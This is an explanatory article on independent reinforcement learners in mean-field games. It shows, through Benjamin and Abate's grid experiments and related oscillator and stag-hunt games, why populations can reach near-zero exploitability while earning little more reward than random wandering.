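# Independent reinforcement learners in large populations: low exploitability without better returns

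## What are independent learners, mean-field games and exploitability?

An independent learner is a program that learns by trial and error in an environment it shares with other learners, which it treats as part of that environment. Large populations of such learners are of interest wherever many machines must act at once without a common controller, as in robot swarms, driverless traffic or sensor networks. Researchers usually judge such a population by how close it is to an equilibrium, a state in which no agent could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, and they usually measure that distance by exploitability. In grid experiments by the Oxford computer scientists Patrick Benjamin and Alessandro Abate, populations of independent learners could have low exploitability while earning hardly more reward than they had at the start.

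### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through repeated interaction with an environment. At each step the agent is in some state, say a square on a grid, and picks an action, say a move to the next square. The environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, written π. A policy may be random, in which case it gives a probability for each action in each state. The goal, as Murphy (2024) puts it in *Reinforcement Learning*, is a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. In tasks without a fixed end, later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ at each step, and the discounted sum is the return:

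return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Benjamin and Abate's grid experiments use γ = 0.9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return then cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that collects a reward of 0.25 at every step has a return of 2.5.

Many algorithms, including those discussed here, use a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on. After each step, the agent moves its estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the next step. Once the estimates are reasonably accurate, the agent improves its policy by shifting probability towards actions with higher Q-values.

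The obvious way to extend this to many agents is to treat the whole population as one large agent that chooses a joint action in a joint state, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five actions (four directions and staying put), two agents have 25 joint actions, ten have almost ten million, and 250 have about 10¹⁷⁵. Joint states multiply in the same way. Benjamin (2025), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games and Control*, puts the practical limit of ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning in the low tens of agents. Having each agent learn for itself does not solve the problem if each still has to keep track of all the others. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022), in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, note that the computing burden on each agent then grows exponentially with the size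 of the population, which is known as the "curse of many agents".

### Three ways to train a population

An independent learner avoids the curse by ignoring the other agents and running a single-agent algorithm on its own states, actions and rewards. On a grid of 64 squares with five actions, its Q-function is a table of 320 numbers, however many other agents there are. But the others are learning too, so the environment each agent faces keeps changing. Yongacoglu and colleagues report that using single-agent methods directly has had mixed success even in small groups.

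In central-agent training, one agent learns from its own samples and all the others copy its policy, so the whole population always follows the same policy. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games* (Benjamin and Abate, 2023) uses the first agent on the list, an arbitrary choice, to estimate the Q-function and compute each new policy. The justification is that the agents are interchangeable, so any one of them can learn for the rest.

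In networked training, each agent first updates its own policy from its own experience, as in independent learning. In a round of exchange, each agent then estimates the return of its new policy over a short run and broadcasts the policy and the estimate to its neighbours. It picks a policy to follow from its own and those it received, and is more likely to pick one with a higher estimate. A policy with a high return can therefore spread even if an agent found it by luck. With no rounds of exchange, networked training is the same as independent learning.

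In all three arrangements in these experiments, each agent looks at its own state and chooses its own move. The arrangements differ in whose experience shapes a policy and in whether a good policy can spread from one agent to another.

The central agent in Benjamin and Abate's work knows its own state and learns about the rest of the population only through the rewards and transitions it experiences. Benjamin calls this "central-agent learning" instead of the usual "centralised learning" to reduce confusion with centralised training for decentralised execution, which *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes as the most common approach in cooperative multi-agent learning. The main policy-based methods in that approach train a shared critic, a function that estimates the joint value for all agents, and use it to update a separate policy for each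 agent. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that during training these methods may use information that no agent will have when it acts, including the other agents' policies. A failure of central-agent training is therefore not much evidence against methods with a shared critic.

### Mean-field games

A mean-field game instead handles a large population by changing how the problem is described. The idea comes from statistical physics. Two groups, Lasry and Lions in one and Huang, Caines and Malhamé in the other, brought it into game theory in 2006 and 2007, according to the survey *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2022). Suppose that all agents have the same rewards and move by the same rules, and that others affect an agent only through how many of them are in each state. Then the agent needs to know only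 the distribution of the population over states, which is called the mean field and written μ. On a grid of 64 squares, μ is a list of 64 proportions, whether the population is 250 or a million.

The theory goes on to assume infinitely many agents. One agent among infinitely many cannot shift μ by anything it does, so from its point of view μ is a fixed feature of the environment, and finding the best policy becomes an ordinary single-agent problem. Let V(π, μ) be the return of an agent that follows π while the population has the distribution μ. An equilibrium with a steady population is then a pair (π\*, μ\*) that meets two conditions:

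optimality: V(π\*, μ\*) = max over π of V(π, μ\*)

stability: μ\*(s) = Σ μ\*(s′) π\*(a′|s′) P(s | s′, a′, μ\*), summed over all s′ and a′

The first condition makes π\* a best response, meaning that no policy earns more against this distribution. In the second, P is the probability of arriving in state s after taking action a′ in state s′. This condition requires that if the population is distributed according to μ\* and everyone follows π\*, it is still distributed according to μ\* one step later. The proportion of agents in each state stays the same, even though individual agents may keep moving between states.

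A single-move game from Laurière and colleagues illustrates the two conditions. People choose where to put their towels on a beach. Each loses reward in proportion to their distance from an ice-cream stall, and also loses the logarithm of the density of people at their chosen spot. At equilibrium, the density falls exponentially with distance from the stall, so that every spot gives the same reward. If everyone crowded around the stall instead, a person would gain by moving somewhere quieter, and if everyone spread out evenly, those at the far end would gain by moving closer.

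Real populations are finite, so the usefulness of these ideas depends on how well the infinite game approximates the finite one. *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* (Yardim, Cayci and colleagues, 2023) restates the standard result that if N agents all adopt π\*, none of them can gain more than an amount of order 1/√N by deviating, so quadrupling the number of agents halves the bound.

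In *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) prove the bound for games that meet two conditions. Rewards and movements must vary smoothly with the distribution, and the dynamics must never drive two different distributions further apart. The bound includes a factor of (1 − γ)⁻³, which is 1,000 at γ = 0.9. For 250 agents, the whole expression then comes to about 63, before any constant, while the largest possible return is 10. The theorem therefore gives the rate at which the error shrinks, but no useful number for a population of that size. Without the condition on the dynamics, the error can shrink much more slowly. They construct a game with six states in which, at γ = 0.9, it takes almost a hundred times as many agents to halve the guaranteed minimum gain.

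The grid games behind the main evidence meet the condition on the dynamics, because where an agent ends up does not depend on where the others are. The smoothness condition is harder to meet. One of the games has a logarithmic reward, and Benjamin notes that its steepness can reach order N, which would overwhelm an error term of order 1/√N. For these games it is safer to calculate directly what an agent in the finite population could gain.

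### Exploitability

Exploitability turns the optimality condition into a number. Let μ^π be the distribution that arises when everybody follows π. Then

E(π) = max over π′ of V(π′, μ^π) − V(π, μ^π)

The first term is the return of a single agent that best responds while the rest of the population follows π, and the second is the return of an agent that follows π like the rest. E(π) cannot be negative, because the deviating agent can always choose π itself. It is zero exactly when π is a best response to the distribution that π produces, that is, when π is an equilibrium.

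Exploitability is the difference between the return from the best deviation and the return agents currently earn, so it doesn't measure how high those returns are. Suppose agents in one population earn 2 and the best deviation would earn 2.1, while agents in another earn 9 and the best deviation would earn 9.5. The first population has an exploitability of 0.1 and the second 0.5, so the first ranks better by exploitability even though its agents earn less than a quarter as much.

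In a finite game, where agents may follow different policies, a player's exploitability is the most it could gain by changing its policy while all the others kept theirs. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) averages this quantity over the players and warns that a small average is a weaker condition than a small gain for every player. If one of 250 agents could gain 5 and the others nothing, the average would be only 0.02.

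The stag hunt is a simple game that shows what exploitability leaves out. Two hunters each decide, without consulting each other, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, they catch it and each get 5. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 2, whatever the other does.

| What the two hunters do | Payoffs | Most that each could gain alone | Average exploitability |
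|---|---|---|---|
| stag, stag | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| hare, hare | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| stag, hare | 0 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 2.5 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 5 to 2. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag drops from 2 to 0. Neither hunter gains by switching alone in either case, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria with zero exploitability, even though the first pays two and a half times as much as the second. In a third equilibrium, each hunter chooses stag with probability 0.4. Stag then pays 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average, the same as hare, so neither hunter can change their expected payoff by changing policy alone. Exploitability is again zero, and the expected payoff is 2.

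One equilibrium Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every agent and better for some. Here the stag equilibrium dominates the other two. The prisoner's dilemma is a different problem, because each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. In Laurière and colleagues' large-population version, everyone gets 3 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect, but a lone defector among cooperators gets 4, so universal cooperation is not an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, each player is content to hunt stag if the other does, but players who are hunting hares keep doing so because neither can reach the better equilibrium alone.

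Zero exploitability therefore identifies "the" equilibrium only where there is just one. Benjamin writes that an exploitability of 0 implies that π = π\*, and the theory he builds on assumes a single equilibrium. Regularisation, a bonus added to the reward for keeping a policy random, supports that assumption. In the experiments he sets the bonus to zero because it distorts the equilibrium, but this also removes the basis for assuming that there is only one. He remarks that populations with similar exploitability may differ in their returns, and suggests that some algorithms are better than others at finding the preferable equilibria.

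A population can therefore have near-zero exploitability without having learnt anything useful. This is puzzling because exploitability is meant to identify optimal play, yet agents that still move at random, much as they did before training, can score well on it.

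## Why can a population that wanders at random be at equilibrium?

Benjamin and Abate's game "cluster" is simple enough to work out by hand. A population of 250 agents moves on a grid of 8 × 8 cells. At each step an agent goes up, down, left or right, or stays where it is, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. An agent earns more when more of the population is in its cell, and nothing in the rules marks out one cell as the place to gather. Before rescaling, the reward in cell s is log μ(s), where μ(s) is the share of the population in that cell. Benjamin rescales it so that an agent alone in its cell gets 0 and an agent in a cell with everybody else gets 1:

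r(s) = 1 + log μ(s) / log N

For a cell with n agents, this equals log n / log N. Because of the logarithm, the first few companions add the most reward. With N = 250, a cell needs only 16 agents to give half the maximum reward.

In uniform wandering, every agent picks each of its five actions with equal probability at every step. Benjamin lists this state among the equilibria of the game and gives its reward without deriving either, but both follow from the rules of the grid. Unless attributed to Benjamin, the figures below for his games are calculated from those rules, not measured in his experiments.

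### Why no agent can gain alone

An equilibrium needs a steady distribution and a policy that no agent can improve on. For the first condition, consider two neighbouring cells. An agent in one moves to the other with probability 1/5, and an agent in the other moves back with probability 1/5. The table of transition probabilities is therefore symmetric. Walls do not disturb the symmetry, because a blocked move only raises the probability of staying put, which is 1/5 in the interior, 2/5 at an edge and 3/5 in a corner. If every cell holds 1/64 of the population, the share in cell s one step later is

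Σ (1/64) P(s | s′) = (1/64) Σ P(s′ | s) = 1/64, summed over all s′

The first equality uses the symmetry, and the second holds because the probabilities of where an agent in s goes next sum to one. A corner, for example, keeps three fifths of its agents and receives a fifth of the agents from each of its two neighbours, which replaces the two fifths that left.

Random movement also spreads the population evenly from any other starting distribution. On this grid, even the unevenness that fades most slowly shrinks by about 3% a step, so it halves every 22 steps. Benjamin's agents take 500 steps between policy updates, which is more than enough time for a population that starts in one corner to fill the grid.

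The second condition is easier. If μ(s) is 1/64 in every cell, then r(s) is the same in every cell. An agent that heads for a corner, one that stands still and one that walks in circles all collect the same reward r at every step, and all have the return r/(1 − γ). So

E(π) = r/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ) = 0

When the agents are spread evenly, every policy earns an agent the same reward, so moving at random is a best response. If they all stood still in an even spread, that would also be an equilibrium with the same reward.

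The measure is working as intended here, because uniform wandering meets both conditions for an equilibrium exactly.

### The lowest reward the population can get

The average reward over the population weights each cell's reward by the share of agents in it:

Σ μ(s) r(s) = 1 + Σ μ(s) log μ(s) / log N = 1 − H(μ) / log N

The entropy of the distribution, H(μ) = −Σ μ(s) log μ(s), measures how spread out the population is. It is 0 when everyone is in one cell and reaches its maximum, log 64, only when the population is spread evenly. The even spread therefore gives a lower average reward than any other distribution, but it is still an equilibrium. With 250 agents and 64 cells, the reward is 1 − log 64 / log 250, or about 0.25 per step, for a return of about 2.5. In each of the 64 best equilibria, one for each cell, the whole population occupies the same cell and gets a return of 10.

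"Cluster" is the reverse of an older test problem called "exploration", in which the reward is −log μ(s) and agents do better by avoiding one another. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games* that the average reward in that game is exactly H(μ), so the even spread is the best possible outcome. Changing the sign of the reward makes the even spread the worst outcome, but it is still an equilibrium because the reward is still the same in every state.

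Benjamin remarks that in dispersal games, a policy of moving at random may already be close to the equilibrium before any training, which is partly why he chose games about gathering. How close it is depends on the map and the time allowed. *Efficient Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that uniform random movement does not reach an even spread before the episode ends when walls divide the space into rooms.

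A theorem explains why exploitability is a good guide in "exploration" and a poor one in "cluster". Suppose the population has a utility F(μ) that depends on its distribution μ. Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2022), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, showed that if F is concave, or dome-shaped, the distributions that maximise it are exactly the equilibria of a certain mean-field game. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) restates the result, with each agent's reward in that game being the gradient of F, the rate at which utility grows as agents are added to a state.

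Entropy is concave, so the theorem covers "exploration". In "cluster" the utility is negative entropy, which is convex. At an equilibrium, no single agent can find a direction that increases the utility. If the utility is concave, this means the population is at the maximum. But negative entropy is also flat at its minimum, where the population is evenly spread, so the even spread is an equilibrium even though it has the lowest utility.

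If travel time does not matter, a lone deviator's gain corresponds to the height along a line tangent to the dome or bowl. The dome in "exploration" lies below its tangent lines, so the population's shortfall from the optimum can never exceed its exploitability. The bowl in "cluster" lies above its tangent lines, so the shortfall is at least as large as the exploitability and may be much larger. At the even spread, for example, the shortfall is 0.75 per step and the exploitability is 0.

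### A population of 250 instead of infinity

The calculation so far puts exactly 1/64 of the population, or 3.9 agents, in each cell. With 250 agents moving independently, the number in a cell fluctuates, and each agent always counts itself. An agent shares its cell with B others, where B follows a binomial distribution with 249 trials and probability 1/64. Its reward is log(1 + B) / log 250, which averages 0.27, so the return from uniform wandering is about 2.7, a little above the mean-field figure of 2.5.

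Exploitability remains exactly zero. Under Benjamin and Abate's definition, a policy can use only the agent's own position, so the other agents' moves don't depend on where the deviating agent is. Each of them is equally likely to be in any cell at any time. The number of companions the deviator meets therefore has the same distribution wherever it goes. This makes uniform wandering an exact Nash equilibrium of the game with 250 agents, without relying on the general approximation theorems.

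The equilibrium depends on how little the agents can see or remember. If an agent could observe the numbers in nearby cells, or remember its last reward, it could gain a little by waiting wherever a crowd had formed by chance, particularly in corners, which agents leave more slowly.

Benjamin also ran the game with 250 agents on a grid of 16 × 16 cells, where the entropy formula fails. It gives 1 − log 256 / log 250, which is slightly negative, although no reward in the game can be below 0. There is less than one agent per cell on average, but an agent's own cell always contains at least that agent. The binomial calculation gives a reward of about 0.10 per step and a return of 1.0. The formula is a good approximation only when a typical cell holds several agents. The argument for zero exploitability does not use the formula and also holds on the larger grid.

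### Exploitability rises before it falls

Exploitability is zero when the agents are evenly spread and zero again when they all stand together. Between the two it has to rise. Suppose that a share p of the population has settled in one cell while the rest still wander over all 64. The full cell then holds p + (1 − p)/64 of the population and every other cell holds (1 − p)/64, so the full cell has 1 + 64p/(1 − p) times as many agents as any other. A wanderer that moves there for good raises its reward by the logarithm of this ratio, divided by log 250. Agents already in the cell gain nothing by moving. Averaged over the population, the gain per step is about

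(1 − p) · log(1 + 64p/(1 − p)) / log 250

| Share of agents settled in one cell | Average reward per step | Average gain from deviating, per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

As more agents settle, the full cell becomes more attractive, but fewer agents remain outside it. Exploitability is the product of these two effects and peaks when about 30% have settled. When the first tenth of the population settles, exploitability climbs to four fifths of its peak, while the average reward hardly changes. A population in which half the agents have settled earns twice as much as one that wanders, but its exploitability is far higher.

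The formula ignores a factor of 63/64, which accounts for wanderers passing through the full cell. It also becomes unreliable once about three quarters of the agents have settled, because there is then less than one wanderer per cell, as on the larger grid. Most importantly, it ignores travel. With a discount factor of 0.9, the walk to the full cell cuts a deviator's gain to about half if that cell is in a corner and to about two thirds if it is near the centre, but the gain still rises and then falls.

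Benjamin gives the same explanation in words for the exploitability curves in his experiments, some of which rise before falling to zero. He warns that independent learners may therefore have lower exploitability than other populations at some points without performing well. His claim elsewhere that an agent cannot gain much by deviating from a policy that clusters badly is too general. It is true when the agents have not clustered at all, but a deviator has the most to gain when a third of them have gathered and the rest are scattered.

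### Why clusters form in corners

All 64 cells are equally good places to gather, but Benjamin reports that populations that gather usually end up in a corner. He attributes this to the walls. Three of the five actions keep an agent in place if it is in a corner, compared with two at an edge and one in the interior. He argues that agents moving at random therefore spend more time in corners and drift towards them.

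This cannot be right for exactly uniform movement, since every cell then has the same long-run share. An agent that reaches a corner stays longer, 2.5 steps on average against 1.25 in an interior cell. But agents can enter a corner from only two neighbouring cells, compared with four for an interior cell, so they arrive half as often and the two effects cancel.

The drift requires policies that are no longer quite uniform. Suppose an agent moves up with probability 0.25, down with 0.15, left with 0.25 and right with 0.15, and otherwise stays put. In the long run it spends about 17% of its time in the top left corner, more than ten times what it would if it spent equal time in every cell. This is only a sketch, because a learner's early policies are very unlikely to have the same bias in every cell, but it shows how walls can turn a modest directional bias into a crowd. The crowd then raises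 the reward in that corner, and the effect can reinforce itself, as Benjamin says.

### Populations split into groups

Many equilibria in which the population is divided lie between the single cluster and the even spread. In the family Benjamin describes, the population occupies k of the cells, in shares α₁, …, αₖ that add up to 1. An agent that moves to an empty cell is alone there and gets 0, so he concludes that staying within the occupied cells is a best response. He treats uniform wandering as the limiting case in which k reaches 64.

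If the k groups are equal, the average reward is 1 − log k / log N. The return is 8.7 with two groups, 7.5 with four, 5.0 with sixteen and 2.5 with sixty-four. Each doubling of the number of groups lowers the return by the same amount, so a population that has gathered into a few groups already has a much higher return than one that wanders.

Benjamin's argument rules out moves to empty cells, but it does not rule out moves to a fuller group. If 60% of the agents are in one cell and 40% in the cell next to it, an agent in the smaller group gains by stepping across. The shares therefore cannot be arbitrary. Unequal groups can persist only where the walk between them is expensive enough. Suppose that two groups are d moves apart with empty cells in between. An agent that leaves the smaller one gets nothing for d − 1 steps and the higher reward from then on, so it prefers to stay if

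r(smaller group) ≥ γ^(d−1) · r(larger group)

For neighbouring cells d is 1, and any difference in reward draws agents across. Opposite corners of the 8 × 8 grid are 14 moves apart, and 0.9¹³ is about 0.25, so agents in the smaller group have no reason to leave if they earn more than about a quarter of what the larger group earns. Five agents in one corner and 245 in the other meet that condition, because the five get 0.29 per step and could get almost 1.00 after the walk. So Benjamin's family does contain very unequal splits, sustained by distance and discounting.

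He also describes what such states would look like in training. Agents might never gather, or might form isolated groups that never discover one another. The population might also move back and forth between several meeting places, but then its distribution is not steady, so the state is not a stationary equilibrium even if its return is poor.

### A game in which wandering is not an equilibrium

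In Benjamin's second game, "target agreement", the four corners of the grid are targets, and the agents have to agree on one of them. An agent at a target with at least one other agent gets a reward equal to the share of the population there. Every other agent gets −1. Benjamin rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, −1 becomes 0 and a reward of 0 becomes 0.5.

On the 8 × 8 grid, an agent that wanders uniformly is at a target only one sixteenth of the time, and its return is about 0.3. A single agent can do much better by walking to the nearest corner and staying there. Each cell holds almost four of the others on average, so at least one other agent will be there at 98% of steps. The agent therefore avoids almost all of the penalty, and its return, including the walk, is about 3.7. On the 16 × 16 grid it would be alone at a target 38% of the time, but going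 there would still raise its return from 0.05 to about 1.6.

Uniform wandering is therefore far from an equilibrium in this game. Cells differ in reward even when the population is evenly spread, so the second step of the argument for "cluster" fails here. Benjamin thinks independent agents most likely keep moving at random in all his experiments. If they do so in "target agreement", their true exploitability is high, and any low measured value would need another explanation.

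"Target agreement" has poor equilibria of a different kind. Suppose a quarter of the population stands at each corner. Each agent gets an unscaled reward of 0.25, a quarter of what it would get if the whole population stood together. After rescaling, its return is 6.25 out of 10. An agent that leaves incurs the penalty on the way and gets practically the same reward at the next corner. Nobody gains by moving, so exploitability is zero. Benjamin includes such splits among the equilibria but writes that the separate groups incur the penalty for being too small. By his own definition they do not, because the penalty applies only to an agent that is alone. The groups get lower rewards because each contains only a fraction of the population.

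### Oscillators that do not synchronise

Mathematicians had studied the same kind of equilibrium years earlier, in games about synchronisation. The Kuramoto model describes many oscillators, such as flashing fireflies or firing neurons, that influence one another's timing. When the influence is weak they stay out of step, and above a critical strength they synchronise. *Synchronization of Coupled Oscillators is a Game* (Yin, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) turned this model into a game. Each oscillator has a phase, which is its position on a circle, and noise keeps disturbing it. The oscillator can speed up or slow down, but it incurs a penalty for doing so and another for being out of phase with the others.

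If the phases are evenly spread around the circle, an oscillator's cost for being out of phase is ¼ at every position. Trying to change position would add a control cost without reducing this one, so the best choice is to apply no control, and noise alone keeps the phases evenly spread. Yin and colleagues call this the incoherence equilibrium and describe the agents as having "opted out" of the game. The reasoning is the same as for "cluster", with a circle in place of the grid.

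Carmona, Cormier and Soner (2022), in *Synchronization in a Kuramoto Mean Field Game*, proved that incoherence is an equilibrium however strongly the oscillators want to align. Let κ be the weight on alignment relative to effort, σ the strength of the noise and β the rate at which oscillators discount future costs. Synchronised equilibria also exist once κ exceeds

κ_c = βσ² + σ⁴/2

With β = 0.5 and σ = 1, the critical value κ_c is 1. In a simulation at κ = 2, a population that began in two clusters soon merged into one. Munoz (2026), in *Uniqueness of synchronized stationary equilibria in the Kuramoto mean field game*, has since shown that there is no synchronised stationary equilibrium at or below κ_c and exactly one above it, apart from rotations around the circle. These rotations correspond to the choice of cell in "cluster".

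A version with two states is closer to a grid. In *Synchronization Games*, Höfer and Soner (2024) penalize each agent in proportion to the share of the population in the other state. An even division is always an equilibrium, and above a threshold there are two more, each with a majority in a different state. They connect this to the failure of Lasry–Lions monotonicity, a condition that guarantees a unique equilibrium and typically holds when agents avoid crowds. The beach game of towels and ice cream has a single equilibrium because people in it avoid crowds, and Höfer and Soner note that it would have several if people liked company.

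The incoherent state can also be wasteful where it is the natural outcome of the game. In a follow-up paper, *On the Efficiency of Equilibria in Mean-field Oscillator Games*, Yin, Mehta and colleagues (2011) compared the equilibrium with what a planner would choose to minimise the average cost. Let R be the penalty on effort. In the game, the oscillators leave the incoherent state when R falls below 1/(2σ⁴), but the planner would synchronise them once R fell below 1/σ⁴. Between the two values, synchronising would benefit the population, but individual oscillators have no incentive to do it. An oscillator that moves closer to the others lowers their costs as well as its own, and only the planner takes the effect on the others into account.

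Moving carries no penalty in "cluster", so it most resembles the oscillator games in which alignment matters far more than effort. In those games the even spread is an equilibrium, but an unstable one. Below the threshold, every equilibrium path of the oscillator population leads to the even spread, by a theorem in *Convergence of Potential Mean-Field Games via Lyapunov Methods* (2026). Above the threshold, in Höfer and Soner's two-state game, every equilibrium path from an uneven start leads away from the even spread, to a state in which most agents agree. Agents on those paths correctly foresee how the whole population will move, whereas independent learners have only their own rewards to guide them.

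## Why do independent learners stay in the random state?

Uniform wandering is an exact equilibrium of "cluster", so no agent can do better by changing its behavior alone. The population may still drift away from it, because agents learn from imperfect estimates and each update shifts the population's behavior slightly. Whether the population stays depends on how these shifts add up across agents, and on whether later updates amplify or damp them.

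### One learning cycle

Benjamin's agents repeat the same cycle 200 or 400 times. At the start of a cycle, each learner sets all 320 entries of its Q-table to 10, the largest possible return. It then follows its current policy for 500 steps and stores every step: the cell, the action, the reward, the next cell and the next action. Only then does it learn. It goes through the stored steps 100 times in random order, and each time moves the entry for that cell and action a tenth of the way towards a new target:

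Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.1 [r + 0.9 Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between two estimates of the same return made one step apart. When the learners used each step once and discarded it, instead of making repeated passes, Benjamin saw no noticeable learning in 400 cycles, whichever way he trained the population.

The agent then changes its policy by a method called policy mirror ascent. For each cell it chooses the new action probabilities u that maximise

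Σ u(a) Q(s, a) − (1/2η) Σ (u(a) − π(a|s))²

The first sum favours actions with high Q-values, and the second penalises large changes to the old policy π. The step size η is 0.01. The general method also includes an entropy bonus with a weight λ, which is zero in these experiments. As long as no probability reaches zero, the solution is

new π(a|s) = π(a|s) + η [Q(s, a) − average of Q over the five actions]

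So only the differences between Q-values matter. If one action's Q-value is 1 higher than the other four, its probability rises by 0.008 and each of the others falls by 0.002. An agent that starts with equal probabilities would need 100 cycles with that advantage before it always chose the better action.

### What the estimates contain when every cell pays alike

When agents wander uniformly at random, the true Q-values are all about 2.7, so an agent with perfect estimates would not change its policy. In practice, the estimates differ between actions.

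One source of error in the estimated returns is that crowds form by chance, so the reward typically varies by about 0.08 either side of its average of 0.27. This adds errors of a few tenths, which move a probability by only a few thousandths.

The starting value of 10 has a larger effect, if the code follows the algorithm as Benjamin prints it. In 500 steps, a wandering agent tries each combination of cell and action 1.6 times on average, but never tries at least a fifth of them. The entries for the untried combinations stay at 10, while the others fall to about 3 or 4. An agent that has tried four of the five actions in a cell then raises the probability of the fifth by about 0.05, only because it has not tried that action recently.

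### Why separate errors hardly move the population

Benjamin and Abate do not make the following argument, and their experiments do not test it. The reward in "cluster" depends on the population's distribution, which depends roughly on the average of all the agents' policies. Suppose that in one update each agent's probability of moving left from a cell changes by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors of 250 agents are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.03/√250, or about 0.002. Some agents go left more often and others less often, so the flow of agents out of the cell hardly changes.

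If every agent copies one agent's policy, their changes don't cancel out, so the average changes by the full 0.03, about 16 times as much as when agents change independently. This ratio is √N for N agents, so it would be 1,000 in a population of a million.

Changes by many uncoordinated agents cancel out, so each learner faces a steady environment. Single-agent methods need this steadiness, which independent learning usually lacks because the other agents' learning keeps changing the environment. The problem here is that every cell in the steady environment gives the same reward.

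With two agents the tie would break more easily. Suppose each chooses a cell, and they earn a reward only if they choose the same one. If one agent favours a cell, the other earns a higher average reward there than anywhere else and soon favours it too. In a population of 250, an agent with a favourite cell adds at most one agent to a cell that already holds about four, while agents with other favourites do the same elsewhere.

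### Why averaging cannot be the whole explanation

Averaging cancels errors that differ between agents but preserves any signal they share. If one side of the grid becomes slightly fuller, it gives slightly higher rewards. All 250 agents can learn this, so their responses add up.

A calculation from the rules of the game shows how strong this effect would be with exact Q-values. Suppose the population density changes smoothly across the grid, and each column in the middle holds about 1% more agents than the column to its left. Moving one column to the right then raises the reward by about 0.0015 and the return by about 0.012. The return rises more because an agent that starts on the fuller side tends to stay there for a while. One policy update raises the probability of moving right by about 0.0001 and lowers the probability of moving left by the same amount. Over the next few hundred steps,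 this increases the difference between neighboring columns from 1% to about 1.11%.

The unevenness would therefore grow by about 11% per cycle and double every seven cycles. A population that began with one sixteenth of the unevenness would be four doublings behind, which is a delay of less than 30 cycles in a run of at least 200. The agents also share some of their noise from the start, because they all encounter the same crowds that form by chance. So if the agents estimated Q-values well, averaging would delay a crowd but not prevent it.

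Something must therefore weaken the shared signal or work against it, and resetting the Q-table to 10 could do both. An entry that stays at 10 contains no information about where the crowd is. An agent is most likely to leave untried the actions it seldom chooses, so the reset tends to raise the probabilities of unlikely actions and lower those of likely ones. By a rough calculation, this pulls a biased policy back towards equal probabilities at about 10% per cycle, close to the rate at which the shared signal would strengthen the bias.

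If the two effects roughly cancel, a slight unevenness doesn't grow, but a large one can. In a large crowd, agents visit the crowded cell so often that they try every action there, and their true returns are closer to 10, so the reset distorts their estimates less. In that case, unevenness grows only past a threshold, and the factor of 16 matters again. One agent's errors, copied by everyone, might push the population past a threshold that 250 separate sets of errors never reach.

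The calculation covers only small departures from the even spread, and it assumes that the average policy determines the distribution, which is not quite true. If some agents persistently drift left and others right, the average policy is unbiased, but more agents end up at the sides of the grid and fewer in the middle. One could easily test the explanation by running independent learners that keep their old Q-table from one cycle to the next, or that start each cycle from a lower value. If they still wandered, the reset would not be the cause.

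### Why no crowd may ever form

Benjamin's explanation also depends on a critical mass. Of his three poor outcomes (no gathering at all, isolated groups, or switching between meeting places), he thinks the first is "most likely" for independent learners. They can align their policies only through the rewards they receive, and too few ever gather in one place to make that place stand out. He infers this from returns that hardly rise. The measures he reports (exploitability, return and policy divergence, which is how far the agents' policies differ from one another) don't record where the agents are.

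For "cluster", the returns do support part of the inference, because the average reward can be close to its minimum only if the population is spread almost evenly. A split into two equal groups would give a return of 8.7. But the returns do not establish that the agents still move at random, since agents that each paced back and forth along their own route would earn about the same if the routes covered the grid evenly. A small group could also go unnoticed, because the average reward rises only from 0.25 to 0.27 when a tenth of the population settles in one cell.

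The explanation fits Benjamin's results for "target agreement" less well. He notes that when he added 200 agents partway through training, independent learners had hardly improved their returns in "cluster", unlike in "target agreement". The rules of the two games may explain the difference. In "target agreement", an agent earns a reward for staying on a corner even while everyone else wanders, so it has a reason to stay there from the first cycle. In "cluster", an agent has no such reason to stay in place until others have gathered.

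### What the convergence guarantee promises

Yardim and colleagues proved in 2023 that independent learners can converge to an equilibrium, which seems to conflict with how little their returns rise in "cluster". Their algorithm is the one Benjamin built on, without the repeated passes through stored steps. Under their conditions, the policy πᵢ of every agent i ends up close to the equilibrium policy π\*:

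E ‖πᵢ − π\*‖₁ ≤ ε + O(1/√N)

The distance on the left is the sum of the differences in action probabilities in the cell where the two policies differ most, and is at most 2. The designer can make ε as small as desired by collecting enough samples before each update. The number required grows as 1/ε² with central-agent training and as 1/ε²⁺ᵃ with independent learning, where a is zero or more and depends on the game. If a were 1, halving ε would take eight times as many samples with independent learning, compared with four times as many with central-agent training.

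Independent learners need the extra samples because their policies diverge. Each learner sees different samples and so makes a different update. An agent that estimates its Q-values in this mixed population gets different values than it would if everyone followed one policy. Yardim and colleagues bound the resulting error by a term proportional to the average distance between the agents' policies and a reference policy. More samples make the updates more alike and keep this term small.

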